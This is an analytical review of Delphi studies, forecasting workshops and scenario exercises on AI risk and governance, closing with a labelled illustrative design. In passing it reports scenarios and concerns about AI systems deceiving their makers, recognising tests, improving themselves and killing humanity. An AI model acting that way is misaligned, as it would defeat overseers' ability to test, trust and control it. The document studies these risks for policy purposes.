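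The organisers chose participants for their opposing views, so the gap between the groups doesn't show how divided AI experts are in general. The estimates also date from early 2023, and AI has advanced a great deal since then. By 2030, events will have settled most of the short-term questions, making it clearer which group forecast better. The organisers leave open how much short-term accuracy should count in favour of that group's estimate for 2100.

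### Three rounds with 272 experts

Saeri and colleagues ran a much larger exercise, this time a Delphi study. Experts needed at least two years' experience in a relevant role or three substantial research contributions on AI risk or governance to qualify. Each expert rated only the risks they knew about, so the number of experts per risk ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for a lack of transparency in AI systems.

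The rounds took place in September, October and November 2025, and 214 of the 272 experts (79 per cent) completed all three. Between rounds, the experts saw histograms of the ratings, anonymous comments from other experts, and summaries of the comments. This feedback showed where experts disagreed. On the risk of AI pursuing its own goals, for example, some experts feared sustained cyberattacks on vital infrastructure by 2030, while others found the risk implausible with current designs, according to an AI-generated summary.

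Experts who returned for a later round found their earlier answers already filled in, which saved time and probably helped to keep people in a long survey. But someone in a hurry could leave an answer unchanged without reconsidering it, so an unchanged answer is weak evidence of a settled view. In their main results, Saeri and colleagues report the final ratings but not how much they had changed, so these results can't show whether the exchange narrowed the disagreement.

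For each risk, the experts judged how vulnerable seven types of actor were and how much responsibility each had for dealing with it. The actors included AI developers, users and people affected by AI without using it. The experts rated users and affected people as the most vulnerable, and put most of the responsibility on governance bodies and the developers of general-purpose AI. The panel reached consensus in 81 per cent of cases where the median rating was "extremely vulnerable", compared with 14 per cent where it was "moderately vulnerable".

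### Why agreement gathers at the extremes

The consensus criterion may partly explain the contrast between 81 and 14 per cent. It required at least 90 per cent of the answers to be within one point of the median on a five-point scale, and more than 60 per cent to be exactly on the median. Saeri and colleagues give the second threshold as 60 per cent in their methods section but 50 per cent in a supplement, and they leave the second condition out of their chart captions.

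The second condition is much easier to meet at the end of the scale. If the median is 5, the highest possible rating, more than half of the panel must have answered 5. A threshold of 50 per cent is then impossible to miss, and one of 60 per cent is not far off. A median of 3 gives no such guarantee, because the experts who didn't answer 3 can be on either side of it. Here are two invented panels of twenty:

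| Ratings | Median | Within one point of the median | On the median | Standard deviation | Consensus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thirteen 5s, five 4s and two 1s | 5 | 90% | 65% | 1.2 | Yes |
| Six 2s, eight 3s and six 4s | 3 | 100% | 40% | 0.8 | No |

The first panel reaches consensus even though two of its members think the actor is not vulnerable at all. The second panel's ratings are closer together, but it does not reach consensus. If the organisers applied both conditions, the rule could have caused some of the lack of agreement in the middle.

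The contrast would be more informative if they applied only the condition in the captions. Agreement would then be easier to reach in the middle of the scale, where a one-point margin covers three ratings instead of two, and the panel would still have failed to reach it there. Saeri and colleagues think the experts were less certain about intermediate cases, such as sectors where it isn't yet clear how people will use AI. That explanation is plausible under either rule, but the choice of rule affects how much of the contrast it has to account for.

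### Severity without a consensus rule

Saeri and colleagues asked each expert to divide 100 percentage points among five levels of harm for each risk, from negligible to catastrophic, and did not seek consensus on severity. An expert might give 10 points to negligible harm, 20 to minor, 30 to substantial, 25 to severe and 15 to catastrophic. Asked for a single level, this expert would presumably have answered "substantial", and the data would have omitted the 15 per cent chance of catastrophe. The organisers published the average of these distributions because a consensus rule designed for single ratings made little sense for distributions.

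Collecting a distribution from each expert is a good way to preserve each expert's uncertainty, but averaging the distributions hides differences between experts, much as a median can hide a split between two camps.

The published figures allow a rough estimate of how far the experts differed. For dangerous capabilities, the average answer was 21.5 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 16.9 to 26.4. This interval measures uncertainty in the average, so it is much narrower than the range of individual answers. If all 120 experts who claimed knowledge of this risk rated it, the interval implies a standard deviation of about 27 percentage points. Answers can't go below zero, so many experts must have given figures well below the average and some far above it. This fits the organisers' remark that experts differed most sharply over how likely catastrophe was.

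The study's best-known result is also about averages. The first finding on MIT's web page about the study, *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, is that 18 of the 24 risks have at least a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 if organisations and governments take no additional measures. An average can reach 10 per cent even when most experts gave a much lower figure. If sixteen experts out of twenty said 2 per cent and the other four said 42, the average would be 10. Saeri and colleagues describe their figures as summaries of belief, and the 10 per cent line as a convenient reference point.

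The experts may not have had the same event in mind either. One who was thinking about financial losses and one who was thinking about deaths could both answer 10 per cent while expecting very different futures. The organisers originally set the financial threshold for catastrophe at $10 billion, but raised it to $100 billion after learning in a pilot test that some risks already cause more than $10 billion in damage every year. Severe losses still ended at $10 billion, so a loss of $50 billion didn't belong to any level.

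The selection of experts may have raised the estimates. People who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be more worried than their colleagues, and the participants each rated the risks closest to their own work. Only nine said they worked for a frontier AI company. Saeri and colleagues also note that subject experts often give extreme outcomes a much higher probability than superforecasters do, a difference that also appeared between the two groups in the adversarial collaboration. Superforecasters would probably have given lower figures, but they would have known less about many of the 24 risks.

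### Facts, values and unclear questions

Saeri and colleagues regard the experts' disagreement over vulnerability as largely factual, so better evidence could in principle resolve it. Disagreement over responsibility was largely about values. One expert thought users should bear more responsibility than the developers of general-purpose AI, arguing that a knife manufacturer held responsible for knife crime would end up making blunt knives. Another compared developers to social media companies and wanted the pressure on developers, as the best place to intervene.

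Some experts were still unsure what the questions meant. When rating the harm from AI systems that work better for some groups than for others, one asked whether to measure the total harm or the difference from a world without AI. An AI system that misdiagnoses some patients may do a lot of harm in total but less than the doctors it replaces.

The panel was also divided over which risks mattered most. When the experts named the three risks that worried them most, only 26.8 per cent included weapons and cyberattacks, the most common choice, and 23.5 per cent included power centralisation, the second most common. Had they picked three of the 24 risks at random, 12.5 per cent would have included any given risk. Overreliance on AI ranked eighth among the experts' worries but twentieth for severity, possibly because everyone could choose it as a worry while only people who knew the subject rated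 its severity.

Saeri and colleagues think the Delphi method exposes disagreements like these but does not resolve them. They suggest adversarial collaboration as a next step. Judging by the 2023 exercise, this might show more clearly why experts disagree about catastrophic harm, but it would probably not bring their views much closer together.

### Counting agreement in a policy Delphi

Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues (2025) ran a policy Delphi on European AI governance in mid-2024, reported in *Governing rapid technological change*. To find out where experts disagreed, they invited 203 people from universities, think tanks, industry and EU institutions. Twenty-nine took part, 22 in the first round and 19 in the second, with 12 in both. The panel showed more agreement, or at least more neutrality, than they had expected.

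The counting rule Ojanen and colleagues used explains some of this. They took the two adjacent answers on a five-point scale with the largest combined share, even if one was "neutral", and called that share high consensus above 80 per cent, medium above 70 and low above 60. For example, 41 per cent of the panel thought it unlikely that governments would severely restrict larger and more capable AI models for safety reasons in the next few years, and another 41 per cent were neutral. This was recorded as high consensus, at 82 per cent, although only 46 per cent had called the restrictions unlikely or very unlikely.

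The next table applies a stricter test to five of their statements. It shows the largest share of the panel on one side of neutral, first for how probable the experts thought each outcome was and then for how desirable they thought it was.

| Statement | Consensus reported on probability | One side of neutral, probability | One side of neutral, desirability |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI will develop too fast for governments to keep up | 81%, likely to very likely | 81% likely | 86% undesirable |
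| Safety concerns will lead to severe restrictions on larger models | 82%, neutral to unlikely | 46% unlikely | 48% desirable |
| Robust global governance of AI will exist by the end of the decade | 68%, neutral to unlikely | 37% unlikely | 86% desirable |
| The risk-based approach of the EU's AI Act will prove future-proof | 67%, neutral to likely | 34% likely | 65% desirable |
| EU regulation will hinder innovation and drive companies away | 68%, neutral to unlikely | 46% unlikely | 76% undesirable |

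All five statements have some consensus on probability under the original rule. If consensus requires at least 60 per cent of experts to be on the same side of neutral, only the first statement has it on probability, but four of the five have it on desirability. The experts thus largely agreed on which futures they would like, but much less on which to expect.

Ojanen and colleagues emphasise a related finding, the gap between what the panel wanted and what it expected. On a scale from 1 to 5, robust global governance averaged 4.4 for desirability and 2.9 for probability, and new ways for citizens to take part in AI governance averaged 4.1 and 2.8. This finding doesn't depend on the counting rule. Outcomes that the panel wanted but thought less likely could serve as end states for backcasting.

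Under this rule, the same ratings sometimes counted as agreement in opposite directions. In the second round, 19 experts rated how important the EU's Data Act was for putting the AI Act into practice. Thirty-seven per cent were neutral, 26 per cent thought it somewhat unimportant and 26 per cent somewhat important. Ojanen and colleagues reported a low consensus of 63 per cent, from neutral to either somewhat unimportant or somewhat important, but "no agreement" would have described the result better.

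The experts agreed even less when they ranked five aspects of AI governance by importance. The rank totals from 21 complete rankings were 59, 63, 63, 64 and 66. If the experts had no shared order, each total would be close to 63. Kendall's W was about 0.006, on a scale where 1 means identical rankings, so the experts either ranked the items very differently or found them hard to tell apart. Ojanen and colleagues nevertheless describe the answers as showing agreement on several priorities, with transparency and fairness first and citizen participation last. Several experts complained that the ranking questions were difficult, and the organisers dropped this type of question in the second round.

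Other results are stronger. In the second round, 80 per cent of the panel rejected continued reliance on industry self-regulation, and 84 per cent thought it important to give the authorities enough resources to enforce the AI Act. Neither figure includes neutral answers. But only one member of that panel worked in industry, so the first result is little evidence of whether companies would accept stricter rules. The enforcement result probably depends less on who took part, since companies also benefit from knowing how the authorities will apply the law.

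The study did not test whether exchanging views brought the experts closer together. Ojanen and colleagues gave the second-round panel only general findings from the first round, and asked new questions instead of repeating the old ones. Seven of the 19 experts were newcomers. This design suited the organisers' aim of collecting many policy options and viewpoints, but no expert could revise an earlier answer after reading the reasons against it. The agreement Ojanen and colleagues found therefore either existed from the start or resulted from how they counted it.

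The written comments showed that experts who gave similar ratings for the size of AI risks were often worried about different things, which was not visible in the ratings. Some worried about harm to society in the near and medium term, such as the concentration of power in a few companies, while others worried about long-term threats to human survival, so the two groups might want quite different laws.

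A few of the panel's forecasts can be checked. Ojanen and colleagues noted in 2025 that governments had not introduced concrete restrictions on large models for safety reasons, which is broadly what the panel had expected. This supports the panel's forecast only slightly, because it covered "the next few years" and nearly half of the experts had given a neutral answer that almost any outcome would fit.

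### Looking for agreement on measures

*Exploring ethics and human rights in artificial intelligence* (Stahl, Brooks and colleagues, 2023) describes a Delphi study that was meant to bring experts to agree on the most pressing ethical problems of AI and on what to do about them. The study did not produce that agreement. Its three rounds, held between October 2019 and October 2020, drew 41, 26 and 43 usable responses. The experts named much the same problems as the existing literature, with lack of transparency, lack of privacy and discrimination at the top, but they did not converge on measures to address them.

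In the second round, the experts rated 52 measures for desirability, feasibility and probability. The organisers averaged the three scores and kept the top fifteen measures for the last round, where each expert chose up to three for immediate action. Methods for testing AI systems thoroughly were the most popular choice, with 16 votes from the 43 experts. Their supporters disagreed about who should be responsible for this measure, and their suggestions included "global experts", "Europe" and "industries".

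No legislation made it into the top fifteen, which surprised Stahl and colleagues, since the EU and many governments were discussing laws on AI at the time. The ranking averaged scores for desirability, feasibility and probability, which may help to explain the result. For example, a new law that scored 5, 3 and 2 would average 3.3. A code of conduct that scored 3, 4 and 4 would average 3.7 and rank higher, although the experts wanted it much less. Measures that already existed, such as codes of conduct and expert groups, did tend to score higher for probability than for desirability.

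A shortlist made this way favours measures that are likely to happen anyway. That would be a serious fault in a backcasting study, which looks for routes away from present trends. The organisers could have avoided this by ranking the measures on desirability first and treating low feasibility as a problem to investigate. The cut-off at fifteen was also rather arbitrary, because many scores differed by less than 0.15, a gap Stahl and colleagues considered too small to support an exact ranking.

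Stahl and colleagues offer two explanations for the lack of agreement. The term "AI" covers so many technologies that the experts may have been thinking of different ones. The problems and measures are also closely connected, which makes them hard to rank separately. For example, a law might rely on technical standards that would be of little use without it. Both explanations are reasonable, but the study's design also gave the experts little chance to converge. They listed ideas in the first round, rated them in the second and chose between them in the third, so they never answered the same question twice. The responses were anonymous even to the organisers, who therefore couldn't check whether anyone had changed their mind.

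The two mostly European panels also disagreed about regulation. The 2020 panel rated legislation poorly, while Ojanen and colleagues' 2024 panel overwhelmingly rejected self-regulation and wanted stronger enforcement of the law. Opinion may have shifted as AI became more powerful and the AI Act took shape, but the two studies also used different questions, scoring methods and experts, so we can't tell how much each of these factors contributed to the difference.

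Saeri and colleagues asked their experts to rate every risk a second time, assuming that governments and organisations would make "pragmatic and cost-effective" efforts to reduce it. The average estimate of the chance of catastrophe from dangerous capabilities fell from 21.5 to 12 per cent, and expected severity fell for all 24 risks. The organisers left the efforts unspecified because they feared that details would sway the answers, so one expert may have imagined compulsory safety tests and another a voluntary code. The lower figures therefore show that the experts thought some efforts could help, but not which ones.

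Ojanen and colleagues, citing a 2025 review of recent Delphi studies on AI by Alon and colleagues, found that very few if any had dealt with specific ways to govern AI. Most were about its use in particular fields, such as healthcare, education or manufacturing. Saeri and colleagues propose a separate Delphi study on how effective and practical different measures would be. Its organisers would have to name each measure and describe the future in which it is supposed to work, because a safety test that would catch the faults of today's systems might miss those of one that recognises it is being tested.

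## Backcasting and scenario exercises on transformative AI

Several exercises have already done part of the work of a Delphi study on measures for transformative AI. RAND asked a small group to work back from two good futures, but nobody rated the measures the group proposed. The forecasting platform Metaculus had experts make numerical estimates about measures, but only five or six people answered each question. The Millennium Project had about 180 people rate rival ways of governing AI, but it did not describe the futures in which those approaches would have to work.

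### Working back from 2045

In June 2024, RAND and the Long Run Institute, which applies history to present-day decisions, brought twelve people together in Washington for a day of backcasting. The participants included business leaders, financiers, technologists, officials and two former members of Congress, one from each party (Lempert, Welburn and colleagues, 2025, *Applying History to Inform Anticipatory AI Governance*). Most already had some connection to one of the organisers.

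In an earlier RAND exercise on road safety, all the participants wanted to end traffic deaths in the United States. The participants in the AI exercise had no shared idea of a good future with AI and no time to develop one, so the organisers wrote or adapted two descriptions of 2045 and gave one to each of two subgroups. In "Rising Choir", people use an AI system to vote directly on everything from drinking fountains to treaties. There are two humanoid robots for every person, and the world economy has grown twentyfold. In "The Singularis", people with and without AI enhancements live together peacefully, work ten hours a week and receive a basic income.

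Each subgroup imagined that it had written a best-selling book in 2045 explaining how this future came about, and a journalist interviewed its spokesperson. Over lunch, the institute's staff presented historical cases on the spread of electricity, late nineteenth-century monopolies and machines that replaced workers. The subgroups then revised their accounts.

The Singularis group produced the clearer path. In it, patients with chronic illnesses would ask for AI implants, regulators would approve these as treatments, and the implants would gradually give people abilities that no one had before. The Rising Choir group spent much of its morning disputing the scenario. Its members doubted that AI would expand the economy twentyfold, which would take growth of about 15 per cent a year for two decades. In the afternoon, they argued that AI would be less transformational than some people expect.

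The workshop produced broad themes, such as the danger of monopolies and the government's lack of technical expertise, but no list of rated measures. Lempert and colleagues argue that imagining different utopias can help identify near-term policies compatible with many of them. The workshop didn't test this idea, because each subgroup worked on only one future and nobody checked its proposals against the other future.

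The organisers thought the historical cases had broadened the afternoon discussion. The cases may have helped, but the participants had also spent the morning on the subject, which could also have broadened the discussion. The organisers made no formal evaluation and suggest that future studies compare workshops with and without the historical cases.

### Putting numbers on the steps

In 2023, Metaculus and the Future of Life Institute, an organisation that campaigns on AI risk, held a two-day workshop for about twenty forecasters and subject experts. Aldred (2023), in *AI Risk & Policy Forecasts from Metaculus & FLI's AI Pathways Workshop*, describes the four versions of 2030 that the organisers wrote:

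- In "The Pause Perdures", society has decided not to build AI much more capable than GPT-4, and enforces the limit.
- In "Gatekeeper", an international body controls a single superintelligent system and prevents anyone from building a rival.
- In "Accelerando, Diminuendo", people have handed more and more decisions to competing companies' systems. The human population is falling sharply, but few people know it.
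- In "Crash on Takeoff", a company has secretly used AI to improve AI, and humanity is extinct.

The experts identified and ranked developments that would push the world towards each future. The organisers then matched about twenty of the most important developments with possible government policies or agreements between companies. Small groups forecast how likely the policies were and what difference they would make.

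One worry was that programs built around language models would repeatedly improve themselves. The forecasters considered a rule to stop models from calling themselves through an API, the interface that lets one program use another. They put the chance of such self-improvement at 90 per cent without the rule, 67 per cent with it, and 60 per cent if the United States also banned the open release of models above a certain level.

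The API rule seems to achieve most of this reduction, but the panel's other forecasts suggest otherwise. They gave the rule a 7 per cent chance of existing by 2027, and gave the rule and the ban together a 5 per cent chance. The ban would therefore accompany the rule in five cases out of seven. If the chance of self-improvement is 60 per cent in those five cases and 67 per cent across all seven, it must be about 84.5 per cent in the other two:

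(5 × 60 + 2 × 84.5) / 7 = 67

On these figures, the API rule alone would lower the chance only from 90 to about 84 per cent. The forecasters may not have believed this, since medians from a few people need not be consistent with each other. Governments that adopt such rules may also take other precautions, which would explain part of the reduction. Organisers who want to know what a measure would do by itself should ask forecasters to consider it in isolation.

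The workshop preserved a range of futures but mostly reported forecasts as medians, so readers can't tell whether the five or six people who contributed to a figure agreed. Aldred does give quartiles for the number of developers at the forefront when transformative AI arrives. The median was four, and the middle half of the estimates ran from two to seven.

Events have since settled some of the questions. The panel gave a 15 per cent chance that developers would have to report large training runs by 2026. President Biden ordered this in October 2023, about five months after Aldred's report, though President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The panel also gave a 45 per cent chance that open-source developers would match GPT-4 by 2027, and they had roughly done so by 2024. Other low forecasts held up, such as the one for American limits on computing power by 2025. These results are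 too few to judge the panel's skill, but they show that parts of such an exercise can be scored within a few years.

### Rating rival forms of governance

The Millennium Project ran a real-time Delphi on artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defined as AI that can learn, edit its own code and handle new problems at least about as well as people. The Millennium Project's *Requirements for Global Governance of Artificial General Intelligence* (2024) reports that 338 people from 65 countries signed in during the last six weeks of 2023, and 229 of them answered at least one question. (The network's web page, *Global Governance of the Transition to Artificial General Intelligence*, credits 335 people with assessing the proposals, which overstates the number who gave answers.)

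Participants rated the likely effectiveness of five models of global governance. These are the shares for each, calculated from the published counts:

| Model | High or very high | 50/50 | Low or very low |
|---|---|---|---|
| A body of governments, companies and others, assisted by specialised AI systems | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| A UN agency for AGI, with other agencies handling some tasks | 46% | 29% | 24% |
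| AGI that emerges from many developers and that nobody owns | 45% | 30% | 25% |
| The most powerful AI chips in a few internationally supervised centres | 42% | 23% | 36% |
| A UN agency with separate divisions for AGI and other AI | 41% | 33% | 26% |

The organisers' summary ranks the models by the first column alone, which makes the last two look almost equally popular. But many more people expected the supervised chip centres to be ineffective than the other model. One participant saw the centres as a kind of guarantee that might also give a few companies a monopoly, and another thought they would be an attractive target for hackers.

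Nearly as many participants had confidence in AGI that nobody owns as in a UN agency, although the two arrangements are almost opposites. The totals can't show whether two camps each backed a different arrangement or whether many participants thought either could work. The organisers could find out by counting how many participants rated both highly.

The panel came closer to agreement on individual rules. Seventy per cent gave 9 or 10 out of 10 to requiring some way to switch off an AGI that breaks its operating rules. In the third phase of the project, five authors each wrote a scenario to 2035, with outcomes ranging from failure to success. The scenarios preserve some variety, but only among five writers, and a reader can't tell how many of the 229 respondents share any one writer's expectations.

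### One detailed story or a set

The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank, used a more systematic method to choose its scenarios. Its researchers picked nine yes-or-no questions about the future, such as whether AI could at least triple the speed of AI research and whether the United States, China and at least eighteen other countries or regions would sign a binding safety agreement. The answers can be combined in 512 ways. The researchers discarded the combinations they thought inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant and grouped the rest into about ten stories.

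CFG then asked twenty experts from universities, civil society and government for comments, leaving out people from industry to limit the influence of commercial interests. Some of the experts challenged the assumption that an arms race between the United States and China would lead to war, and suggested a long stand-off instead. CFG wrote both endings. It attached no probabilities to any scenario because it wanted policymakers to consider each one seriously.

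*AI 2027*, published in April 2025 by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, tells a single detailed story. It follows a fictional American company almost month by month until its systems automate AI research and become superintelligent. The story splits only near the end, into one version where the race continues and AI kills humanity and another where the company slows down and keeps control.

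*AI 2027* is easy to check because it dates its predictions. In early 2026, its authors graded those for 2025. They estimated that measurable progress had run at very roughly 65 per cent of the predicted pace, and judged most of their qualitative predictions to be on schedule. At that pace, an event that the story places two years after publication would take about three. But the most disputed claims, that AI research will sharply accelerate itself and that the resulting systems will deceive their makers, concern later years, so the 2025 results provide little support for them.

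A story also lets readers find the step at which they stop believing it. In the workshop described in *Scenario Forecasting Workshop*, participants wrote a five-stage story leading to superintelligence, then swapped stories in groups of three and asked how their own forecasts would change if the first few stages came true. Two people who find each other's endings absurd may discover that they disagree about only one stage.

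A story obscures how unlikely it is as a whole. If each of ten steps has an 80 per cent chance given the steps before it, the chance that all ten happen is only about 11 per cent. Adding vivid detail therefore makes a story less likely, but can make readers more confident in it. Some details can also prove right while others prove wrong. One group at the Metaculus workshop wrote a story in which OpenAI develops GPT-5 in mid-2025, which was about right, and China is at least five years behind, which was badly wrong.

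A set of scenarios is better for testing a plan, because a government can see whether the plan would work in several futures. But with ten scenarios and no probabilities, almost anything that happens will resemble one of them. CFG partly addressed this by giving yearly figures for each scenario, including the size of the largest training run. That size initially grows by a factor of 2.5 a year in the slowest scenarios and 3.5 in the fastest. After one year, the largest run in the fastest scenarios would be only 1.4 times the size of the largest run in the slowest, so it would take several years to tell which scenario the world was in.

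The selection can also hide futures. CFG excluded arms races in which AI had not yet automated AI research. Unless there was a safety agreement, it also excluded futures in which one developer led all others by at least a year but the United States led China by less than a year. Taken literally, this rule removes a future in which a Chinese developer is a year ahead. CFG also left out futures with powerful open models but no large-scale misuse. It did not consider them unlikely, but it thought misuse mattered more for policy. A government using the set to decide whether to restrict open models would therefore find no future in which powerful ones did little harm. Applied strictly, the three rules would reduce the 512 combinations to 252.

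Agreement between these exercises is weaker evidence than it may seem, because the same people appear in several of them. Kokotajlo and his co-author Eli Lifland advised CFG, which also used *AI 2027*'s estimates as a ceiling for its own computing figures. Robert Lempert of RAND taught the scenario-writing technique to the organizers of the contest that produced Rising Choir.

### Why backcasting is harder for AI

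The RAND workshop shows how hard it is to choose an end state. Its organisers meant the ten-hour week in The Singularis to be attractive, but some participants pointed out that people gain satisfaction and status from work. The organisers also set aside the risk of extinction to concentrate on hopeful futures. This made the day more constructive, but it also made participants unlikely to raise measures meant mainly to prevent a catastrophe.

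Organisers could choose a less detailed end state that nearly everyone accepts, for example that in 2045 no AI system has caused mass deaths and governments can still restrict any system in use. Like integrated ticketing in the New Zealand transport study, this is easy to agree on because it leaves most of the future unspecified. It would support work on safety measures but give little guidance on jobs or on who should own the technology.

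A more practical problem is time, since a three-round Delphi usually takes months. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) note in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* that four leading AI companies released major new models within 25 days in late 2025. CFG held its structured feedback sessions in November 2024 and added later developments, such as the Chinese company DeepSeek's new models, without another structured round. The pace of change also makes the usual test of stability harder to interpret. If experts change their answers between rounds, they may be responding to each other's reasons or to recent news, so organisers need to ask which. A new model release may change an expert's estimate of when AI can do a programmer's job, but probably not her view of a good society.

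Experts also disagree about whether some measures would help or do harm. In Transpolitica's *Key open questions about the transition to AGI*, an online Delphi open to anyone, one participant said that halting progress would raise his estimate of the chance of catastrophe. He thought people discover AI's dangers by using it while it is still weak, and that after a halt they would face a powerful system without that experience. Supporters of a pause think it would give researchers time to make AI safe before it becomes powerful.

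An average would hide such a split, as it did for the road charge. If half the panel considers a pause very protective and half considers it very harmful, the pause could score the same as a useless measure, even though it may be the most important item on the list to investigate.

Finally, there are few past cases to check a proposed path against, and people interpret even those differently. Some of RAND's participants thought that regulation had killed innovation in American railways, while others blamed the unions. If a panel can't agree on what regulation did to an industry with two centuries of history, it is unlikely to agree from historical analogies on what regulation would do to AI.

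### Should scientists speak with one voice?

Rishi Bommasani, an AI researcher, argued in a 2025 position paper that NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, should lead the work of building scientific consensus on AI policy. In his view, various bodies now produce evidence and a few have begun to summarise it, but no one has the task of establishing what researchers agree on. He proposes that NeurIPS start with pilot projects that draw on the experience of the IPCC, the UN's climate panel.

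A minister who hears one professor call AI an existential threat and another call it ordinary software can't easily tell which view is common among researchers. Unless someone finds out, companies and campaigners can each cite a scientist who agrees with them.

Sarma and colleagues at RAND take nearly the opposite view. (Language models wrote most of their text, which the researchers directed, checked and revised.) They think "structured disagreement matters more than consensus", because officials need to know whether experts differ about facts, theories or values. They point out that defence planners don't wait to agree on how likely an attack is before preparing for it. Governments could treat AI the same way, by planning for several futures and deciding in advance which events would make them change course, such as AI completing, without human help, software projects that last several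 weeks.

Supporters of consensus can reply that defence planners have intelligence agencies to tell them what weapons exist. In AI, experts disagree even about what current systems can do, and someone has to settle this before officials can plan sensibly. A minister who dislikes regulation could also delay it by citing a scenario in which AI progress stalls.

But demanding consensus can also cause delay, because the same minister could insist on waiting until the scientists agree. IPCC assessments take six or seven years, while some of the forecasters whom Sarma and colleagues consider credible expect AGI within one to four years. An annual conference could work faster, but it might still repeat the IPCC's mistake of leaving out a serious danger because its scientists could not agree on a number.

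Bommasani anticipates the objection that AI researchers disagree too much, but his proposal would be useful even if they didn't agree on everything. NeurIPS could report, for example, whether a particular safety test reliably detects deception, since its members can check this by experiment. It would have much less authority on whether to halt development or how to share the profits, because machine-learning researchers have no special expertise on these questions and many work for the companies that a policy would affect. Chatham House, a British policy institute, advises policymakers to ask whose interests the assumptions behind AI policy serve, and they should ask the same of a scientific consensus.

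*AI Scenarios 2030*, from the UK Government Office for Science, is meant to give all government departments a shared baseline, and it stresses that its scenarios are not predictions. Departments can test their plans against the same futures without agreeing on which is most likely, which avoids some of the dispute over whether to seek consensus. But they may all overlook a future that the set leaves out.

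### A design for a panel split over timelines

The following design is an illustration. The panel and all its ratings are invented.

Suppose a government asks twenty experts how to prepare for transformative AI. The organisers must first make sure the experts are forecasting the same event. Sarma and colleagues note that a researcher who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 could both be right, because a capable system may exist long before it is widely used. The organisers therefore ask for the year by which AI will more likely than not be able to do most economically valuable work as well as people can. Ten experts answer 2032 or earlier (the early camp), and ten answer 2045 or later (the late camp).

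The study then has four steps:

1. Each camp describes a good end state for the timeline it expects. The early camp writes that in 2035 very capable AI has existed for three years, has caused no mass deaths and remains under the control of elected governments. The late camp writes that in 2055 AI has changed most jobs over three decades, and people who lost work have shared in the gains.
2. Both camps work back from their end states, propose measures and estimate how long each would take to set up.
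3. All twenty experts rate every measure twice, once on the assumption that the early future is coming and once on the assumption that the late one is. The scale runs from −3 (very harmful) to +3 (very helpful), and everyone gives reasons.
4. The experts read the reasons and rate the measures again. Nobody asks them to agree.

The organisers keep a measure only if, in both futures, each camp gives it a median rating of at least +1 and no more than two of the camp's ten members consider it harmful. Without the second condition, a measure that six members rated +2 and four rated −3 would pass with a median of +2.

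Here are the median ratings after the last round:

| Measure | Early future, early camp | Early future, late camp | Late future, early camp | Late future, late camp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent safety tests before release | +3 | +2 | +2 | +1 |
| Compulsory reporting of AI accidents | +2 | +2 | +2 | +2 |
| Wage insurance for people who lose work to AI | 0 | 0 | +2 | +3 |
| Two-year halt to training larger models | +2 | −2 | +1 | −2 |
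| Open release of the most capable models | −3 | +1 | −2 | +2 |

Safety tests and accident reporting pass if few people in either camp think they are harmful. The government can introduce them without deciding which camp is right about the timeline. The early camp's dates would determine when to start. If a testing system takes three years to set up and has to be running by 2030, work on it must begin in 2027. The late camp sees less urgency but would lose little from an early start.

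Wage insurance fails, although the camps hardly disagree about it. Both consider it useful in the late future and useless in the early one, perhaps because it would arrive too late. They disagree only about which future is coming. A government could draft the law now and bring it into force if AI starts to displace workers gradually. An ordinary questionnaire with one rating per measure would probably have shown the early camp near 0 and the late camp near +3, and the organisers might have wrongly reported a dispute about wage insurance.

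But the camps disagree about the halt and open release even when they imagine the same future, so settling the timeline wouldn't settle either question. The organisers should read the written reasons to find the assumption behind the split, such as whether people learn more about AI's dangers by using it or by studying it before release.

This design could not show which timeline is right or that any of the measures works. The ratings are still forecasts, and two camps that disagree about timelines may share a mistake about safety tests. Experts may also be careless when rating a future they don't expect, so the organisers should check whether the late camp's reasons for its early-future ratings are as detailed as the other reasons given.

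Agreement could also come from vague wording, so the questionnaire would have to specify who runs the safety tests, what they test for and what happens to a model that fails.

The measures that pass may also be too weak. Everyone might support accident reporting while believing that it would barely change the outcome. The organisers should therefore ask participants how likely each end state is with the whole shortlist in place and how likely it is without it. If the early camp puts the chance of a good end state at 55 per cent with the measures and 50 per cent without them, the agreed measures offer little protection, and the government still has to decide on the disputed ones.

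Two experts who both expect transformative AI by 2030 may disagree completely about how hard it will be to control, and that division may matter more than timelines. The organisers could regroup the same ratings by views on control and check whether the same measures pass. If safety tests passed when experts were grouped by timeline but failed when they were grouped by views on control, a shortlist based on timelines alone would have hidden a serious objection.
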